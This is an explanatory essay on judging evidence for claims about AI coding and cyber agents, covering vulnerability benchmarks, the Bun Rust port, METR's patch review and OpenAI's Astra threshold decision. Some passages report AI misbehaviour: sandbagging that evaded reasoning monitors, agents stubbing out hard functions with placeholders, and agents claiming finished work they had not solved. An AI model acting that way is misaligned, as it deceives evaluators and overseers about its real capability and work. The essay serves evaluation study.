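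The evidence on finding flaws was less clear, because every public benchmark of that skill was saturated. Epoch AI instead counted the serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations. The count was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in free use of the model, so the organisations gained a new model and a much larger budget for searching at the same time. An older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws.

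In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier AI tools. Epoch AI concluded that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear and might consist mainly of fewer false alarms and better judgement of severity. Running Mythos Preview and an older model on the same code with the same budget would show how much the new model adds.

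### AISLE's test of small models

*AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by Fort, the founder of the security company AISLE, supplies part of that comparison. Fort gave eight small or cheap models the functions that contained the FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws. All eight recognised the FreeBSD flaw, and one worked out the full OpenBSD flaw. Fort argues that the system around the model matters more than the model.

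The main objection is that pointing a model at the right code removes the hard part. An operating system has thousands of files, but these models received a single function, sometimes with a hint about what to look for. Fort acknowledges that the results are an upper limit on how well the models would do in an unaided search.

A critic then suggested showing the models the FreeBSD function after the flaw had been fixed, as a control. Fort ran six models three times each on the fixed code, and 12 of the 18 runs still reported a flaw. One of the smallest models, GPT-OSS-20b, reported a flaw every time on both versions, so a user couldn't tell from its answer whether the code was safe.

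Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, tested the objection in *Needles and haystacks* (2026) by giving five models the whole file instead of only the function. Each model had eight attempts at each flaw, and none of the 40 attempts at either flaw fully identified it. The models came much closer when they saw only the function.

But whether a search fails also depends on its setup. Vidoc Security took Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models Semgrep had tested, and gave it the code in chunks through a standard review process. Opus reproduced the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs, while GPT-5.4 failed in all three.

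In a follow-up, *System Over Model*, Fort used a simple scanner that examines every file. On the file with the FreeBSD flaw, six models, most of them cheap, found it in 13 of 18 runs and raised only one false alarm in 18 runs on the fixed version. Fort doesn't report finding the OpenBSD flaw this way. A scan of the whole FreeBSD kernel left hundreds of findings to sort through. Fort's team reviewed the 30 to 40 most promising, and some were real bugs. Model use for all this work cost less than $100, not counting the reviewers' time. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar reran the scanner on about 50 files with two open-weight models, which found the flaw on a second run, among many false alarms.

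These tests show that cheaper or older models could find at least some of the showcased flaws with the right scaffold. Finding those flaws is therefore weak evidence that Mythos Preview was a leap. The tests are much less informative about exploitation, since Fort asked the models to describe attacks but not to build them, and AISLE doesn't claim to match Mythos at writing exploits. AISLE sells a rival system that can use many models, so it benefits if buyers think the model matters less, while Anthropic sells models and has the opposite incentive.

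### The port of Bun to Rust

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a popular program for running JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The Zig version had 535,496 lines. The port took 11 days in May 2026, with up to about 64 copies of Claude working at once, and the model use would have cost about $165,000 at public prices. Sumner, who created Bun, used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner.

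There is good evidence that the port works. It passed Bun's existing test suite, which has more than 60,000 tests on Linux, and Sumner reports that no tests were skipped or deleted. According to Sumner, Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code has used the port since June. Willison (2026) found supporting evidence in a copy of Claude Code, which contained a Bun version number that had not yet been officially released. The finished version came out in August (jarred, ciro and colleagues, *Bun 1.4*, 2026).

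The tests didn't catch everything. Sumner lists 19 known regressions, or things that worked before the port and then broke. The team has fixed all of them. In one, a line of code that always ran in Zig disappeared from the public Rust build, which broke automatic page reloading for some web projects.

"One engineer in 11 days" also leaves out what that engineer contributed. Sumner spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, tried the process on three files, and then watched the agents for most of the 11 days. When the agents replaced difficult functions with empty placeholders, he changed their instructions. *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* points out that a similar project would need an engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely thorough test suite and a willingness to spend heavily.

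The port lacks a comparison with what another model or a team of engineers would have achieved. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year, but nobody tested this. Sumner also reports no attempt with an older model, so the port doesn't show how much Fable 5 added. Prisma, which hosts applications, ran the same memory-leak test on the old and new versions of Bun, but that test compares the programs rather than the methods used to write them.

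A controlled test would give several models the same starting code, translation rules, tests, budget and amount of human help. Three full ports with each of two models would cost about $1 million at Sumner's prices, so a tester would probably use a random sample of Bun's components instead. Some tests should stay hidden from the agents, and engineers could be timed porting a few of the same components. Bun's Rust code is now public and newer models may have been trained on it, so a different program would be better for testing them.

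### Devin's launch in 2024

When Cognition launched its coding agent Devin in March 2024, it released a video that appeared to show Devin completing a paid job from the freelance site Upwork. The software engineer Carl Brown later examined the video and argued that Devin had not done what the client asked and had spent time fixing errors in files it had created itself.

Cognition also reported that Devin had resolved 79 of the 570 instances in a random quarter of SWE-bench, or 13.9%. The best earlier result without extra help was 1.96%. Buyers could learn from the benchmark result, but not from the video, that Devin failed on about six in seven instances. The result was also a clear improvement over earlier systems, although those were models without a comparable scaffold.

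### Questions to ask about a demonstration

| Question | What the answer would change |
|---|---|
| Can outsiders test the result? | If so, it can serve as a lower bound. If not, the claim depends on trust in the company. |
| How many attempts were there, including failed ones? | One success in one attempt is consistent with a reliable agent. One in 200 means that success is rare and the cost of the failures matters. |
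| Who chose the task, and when? | If the company chose it after seeing the results, it shows the agent's best work, not its typical work. |
| What did people do after the first instruction? | If they did nothing, the result belongs to the agent. If an expert guided it, a buyer may need a similar expert. |
| How many false alarms or faulty results did people have to sort through? | A large number could make a cheap agent expensive to use. |
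| What did the whole effort cost, including staff time? | The total shows whether a buyer could afford to repeat it. |
| Could the agent have learned or looked up the answer? | If so, the result may not carry over to new problems. |
| Has an older or cheaper system tried the same task with the same budget and help? | If it also succeeds, the result isn't evidence of progress. If it fails repeatedly while the new system succeeds repeatedly, the new system is probably better at that task. |

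## How much evidence each kind of claim needs

The evidence a claim needs depends on what would make the claim false. A single demonstration can be enough for a software maker that needs to fix a flaw, but not for a buyer choosing between two agents.

| Claim | What would make it false | Evidence that suffices | Error to fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It can do this" | The success was copied, or wasn't a success | One success that others can check, with unearned success ruled out | Counting a pass the agent didn't earn |
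| "It cannot do this" | Somebody gets it to succeed | Many failures with good tools, large budgets and a model that was trying | Mistaking a weak test for a weak model |
| "It is better than that system" | The gap disappears under equal conditions | The same tasks and conditions, and a gap too large for luck | Crediting the system with luck or a better setup |
| "It will be useful (or dangerous) in practice" | People achieve no more with it than without it | A comparison in real work, with and without the system | Assuming that a test score carries over |

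Announcements often combine several claims. "Our agent found a flaw that every other tool missed" claims both ability and superiority. Finding the flaw proves only the ability, unless somebody gave the other tools the same code and budget.

### Claims of ability

One verified success sets a lower bound on what a system can do, so the main task is to confirm the success is genuine. Jarmak gives three conditions for treating a passing score as evidence of a capability. The tasks must resemble the work the claim is about, the agent must not have seen the solution before or during the test, and the verifier must reject wrong work.

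An agent's own report that it has finished is not evidence of success. Jarmak cites 1,750 runs of four models on 50 tasks. One model submitted work in every one of its runs, but an outside check found that it had solved the task in only 44% of them.

Showing that an agent reliably does a task takes more evidence than showing that it can. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, argues that nobody should present a single run as proof of reliable capability. To show with 95% confidence that an agent succeeds at least 90% of the time on a task, a tester needs 29 successes in a row (0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12 on AISI's Zero Energy range, which is too few runs to show that level of reliability.

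### Claims of inability

To show that a model can't do something, the tester has to try hard to get it to succeed. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a group of ten government members, warns that weak elicitation can hide a model's abilities. It also warns that tuning the setup too closely to the test can inflate the score. The token budget also affects results, because newer cyber models keep improving at budgets where older ones level off.

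A tester needs about 300 consecutive failures to show with 95% confidence that a model's success rate is below 1%. Even then, the result applies only to the scaffold, prompts and budget that the tester used.

A model might also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model could underperform in evaluations without being caught by monitors that read its written reasoning. OpenAI had pushed the model to evade the monitors, so the result doesn't show that Astra underperforms unprompted. But it does mean written reasoning that shows no sign of sandbagging is weak evidence that a model was trying.

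A tester can also look for inconsistent scores, such as when a model fails easy tasks but solves harder ones of the same kind. An inconsistency is only a reason to investigate, because the difficulty labels may be wrong, as they seem to be on FrontierCyber.

### Claims of superiority

A claim that one system beats another needs the most carefully matched test conditions. The International Network advises evaluators to score every model's output the same way, but allows different prompts when the aim is to measure each model's best performance.

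Showing how much better one system is than another takes more evidence than showing which is better. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the leading US models averaged 28.5, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. These results clearly rank the systems, but the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, so the gap between 17 and 28.5 probably understates how much better the US models are than Kimi K3.

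The claim should also specify what the system is better at. In the Princeton researchers' study of 14 models, accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, but reliability improved only slightly. Reliability here includes how consistently a model behaves and how well it predicts its own failures. A buyer who needs an agent to work unattended therefore can't assume that a higher-scoring model is more dependable.

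### OpenAI's decision about Astra

In August 2026, OpenAI had to act on a claim of inability that it could not support. Its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, has a "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can do either of two things:

- Without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them.
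- Devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, its unreleased model. It had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at the lower "High" level. OpenAI relied on expert judgement and a few days of internal evaluations, which it called preliminary, and the announcement contained no scores. OpenAI nevertheless paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, restricted the model's network access, and began monitoring all its work as an agent.

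On 3 September, OpenAI released Astra with stronger safeguards, as its first model to meet the Critical threshold. The public evidence was still mixed. Irregular reported that month that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. AISI's Zero Energy results, which suggest the opposite, came out only in December.

OpenAI was right not to wait for better evidence, because the two possible mistakes had very different costs. Taking precautions is worthwhile when

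$$p > \frac{C}{e \times L}$$

where *p* is the chance that the model has the dangerous ability, *C* is the cost of the precautions, *L* is the expected loss without them if the model does have it, and *e* is the share of that loss they would prevent. Suppose the precautions cost $20 million and would prevent half of a $2 billion loss. They are then worthwhile if *p* is above 2%. A company that advertised its model as better than a rival's on a 2% chance of being right would almost certainly be misleading its customers.

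The formula doesn't justify every precaution, since *L* is usually a guess and strict limits also keep useful tools from defenders. It also gives outsiders no reason to treat "we cannot rule it out" as proof that a model is capable. A developer may benefit if people think its model is powerful, so a buyer should wait for the scores.

After the release, safety depended on a different claim of inability, that attackers can't get around Astra's safeguards. OpenAI supports this claim with offline tests and attempts by its staff and outsiders to break the safeguards. The strength of that evidence depends on how hard those people tried.

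### Would maintainers accept the patches?

In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR tested whether passing SWE-bench's tests means a patch is good enough to use. It had four active maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) review 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each patch or request changes, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it.

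Maintainers may also reject human work, so METR had them review 47 of the gold patches, which the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would have an adjusted score of 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the agents' patches that had passed the tests. The adjusted scores averaged 24 percentage points below the SWE-bench scores. The maintainers rejected some patches for poor style or for ignoring the project's standards, and others because the patch broke other code or didn't fix the reported problem.

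"About half" is a rough figure, because with 47 gold patches the true acceptance rate for human work could be anywhere from 54% to 80%. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. In the 34% example, that range means the adjusted score could be from about 43% to 63%.

Some of the conditions favoured the agents, since the maintainers ignored missing tests and METR had removed leftover debugging files. But each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer usually revises a patch after review. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the gold patches, which would have put the agents at a disadvantage. METR thinks better prompting might fix many of the problems, and doesn't claim that agents can't write acceptable patches. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, so the rejection rate may be quite different for the models of late 2026.

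Even a patch that maintainers would accept might not save anyone time. METR found in early 2025 that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly with AI, at a time when the best models could solve 40–52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own. Detecting that slowdown required comparing people working with and without the tool.

### Two field tests in cyber defence

In July 2026, AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* described a two-week search for faults in a staging copy of the institute's research platform. The attacker started with an ordinary researcher's access. AISI tried three methods: having a model review the source code, letting an agent probe the system by itself, and having a security researcher direct the model step by step.

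Agents found a serious fault that nobody had noticed, both when working alone and when working with a researcher. An ordinary user could chain five steps to reach other people's data. One model found this attack for less than £150 in tokens, and the whole project used less than £1,000. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. A basic commercial alarm system detected none of the autonomous agent's activity, though a more advanced one flagged some of it.

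Reviewing the source code was the easiest method to start but took the most staff time. It produced the most "high" and "critical" warnings, and experienced engineers had to work out which ones mattered.

The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a broader trial by the UK government. Teams from nine government organisations met weekly for a month to scan public government code with AI models. They recorded 407 findings and spent £13,000 on tokens. In one case, an outsider could have run commands on a government project's build machine by posting a specially worded comment on GitHub. The organisations have fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the findings.

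The token cost comes to about £32 per finding, but that figure is almost meaningless because some findings were already known and under control, and it leaves out the time of the people who checked them. Neither report gives the number of false alarms or shows what the same staff would have found without AI. One government team ran conventional scanners first and passed the results to a model, so it could have counted what the scanners found by themselves, but the published account doesn't include that count.

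The Government Cyber Coordination Centre also concludes that the choice of model matters less than how people use it. AISLE's tests give this some support, but the trial's report has no comparison of models on the same code. The two field tests are good evidence that current models can find serious faults in real systems, but weak evidence of how much those models add to a security team's existing tools.

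### What independence adds

The developer's own figure is often the only one available on launch day. The developer knows the model best and has the resources to test it well, but also chooses which results to publish.

Releasing the transcripts lets outsiders check what the agent did, which helped to explain IQuest-Coder-V1's inflated score. But transcripts can't show runs that the developer left out. *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* (Ghosh, ariG23498 and colleagues, 2026) also says that private methods, code and data make an evaluation harder to scrutinise.

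When an outside group runs the test with the developer's help, as AISI did for its range results, the developer no longer controls the tasks or the scoring. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes AISI's testing as independent and also lists close collaboration with developers. Both descriptions can be true, but an evaluator that needs a developer's cooperation risks losing it by publishing an unwelcome result.

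The strongest support comes from other groups that get a similar answer without the developer's help. For example, CAISI, the testing centre at NIST, judged GLM-5.2 (June 2026) to be similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2 (December 2025), a lag of about six months. That fits the four-to-seven-month lag AISI found on its own cyber tasks. The agreement is reassuring because the tests were different, but both institutes belong to governments with an interest in how Chinese models compare.

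This kind of replication is easiest with open-weight models. To measure the full cyber ability of a closed model, outsiders need its developer to switch off the safeguards, as developers did for AISI. Such access is risky, as AISI's July 2026 incident showed, so developers have good reason to limit it. They also choose who gets it. OpenAI said in August that government agencies and "select AI safety organizations" would test Astra. Such testing is voluntary in the United States, and *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House completed a framework for it the same month.

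Cost is another barrier, and running the model is often the smaller part of it. Twelve runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median price would cost about $2,000, but Zero Energy took five months to design and build. Many outside evaluators also sell services to the companies they test, or compete with those companies. A report should state who paid for the test, who chose the tasks and whether the developer could delay or block publication.

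### Official guidance

Most of the official guidance is voluntary and still in draft. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced the most relevant document, the draft NIST AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026. The draft covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. For reporting, NIST recommends stating the uncertainty, considering results for individual tasks as well as totals, and limiting claims to what the evidence supports. It describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice.

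The comment period ended on 31 March, and NIST's list of updates still showed no final version in early December. The Princeton researchers want the final text to treat reliability as a goal in its own right and to make repeated runs a basic requirement.

The International Network built on that draft in its own guidance for outside evaluators, which AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced on 23 July as the group's first such document. The guidance formally excludes agent evaluations and the interpretation of results, although the group notes that many of the practices also apply to agents. The group also points out that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to be reproducible and to show that their results hold outside the test.

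NIST has two newer drafts. One sets out a four-stage method for organisations that want to build their own tests, and ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) gives 6 October as the deadline for comments. The other, which NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced on 24 November, is more relevant to practical value. It covers uplift studies, which measure how much better people do a task with AI than with their usual tools. Both field tests lack this comparison. Comments on the uplift draft are open until 22 February 2027.

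NIST has also started testing models on data it keeps secret from developers. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, the programme begins with models that interpret images, so it doesn't yet help anyone choosing a coding agent.

### A checklist, applied to one claim

The first column below is a checklist for any claim about a coding or cyber agent. The other two apply it to AISI's claim that a model found a five-step attack on its cloud platform for under £150.

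| Question | Disclosed? | What AISI published |
|---|---|---|
| What exactly is the claim? | Yes | A model found a working attack on a realistic system. This is a claim of ability. |
| Which model and scaffold? | Partly | The model is unnamed. The autonomous agent ran in Inspect, AISI's own testing software. |
| What was the task, and who chose it? | Yes | AISI chose a staging copy of its own platform and gave the attacker a researcher's access. |
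| What were the limits, and were safeguards on? | No | It gives the money spent, but no limit per run and nothing about safeguards. |
| How many attempts were there, including failures? | No | There is no count for any model or method. |
| Who or what confirmed the success? | Yes | AISI's engineers checked findings against the code and the live system. |
| Could the agent have copied the answer? | Partly | Nobody had discovered the fault before, so a published solution is very unlikely. AISI doesn't mention a check for shortcuts. |
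| How much did people help? | Partly | Agents found the fault both alone and with a researcher. AISI doesn't say which way the £150 attack was found. |
| What is the baseline? | No | Engineers doubted that a routine review would find the fault, but nobody tested this. There are no scores for other models. |
| How many false alarms were there? | Partly | Many warnings from the source-code review were overstated, but there is no number. |
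| What was the full cost? | Partly | The token costs are there, but not the cost of two weeks of staff time. |
| Who can check the result? | Partly | AISI doesn't sell models, but it tested its own system, and outsiders can't repeat the test. |

The evidence supports the claim of ability well, because the fault was real, new and confirmed by people who knew the system. The gaps would matter much more if AISI had claimed that the model finds such faults reliably, beats other models or saves money, but it claimed none of these. Publishing the model's name and the number of attempts would have taken almost no effort and given other security teams a first idea of what to expect from spending £150 themselves.
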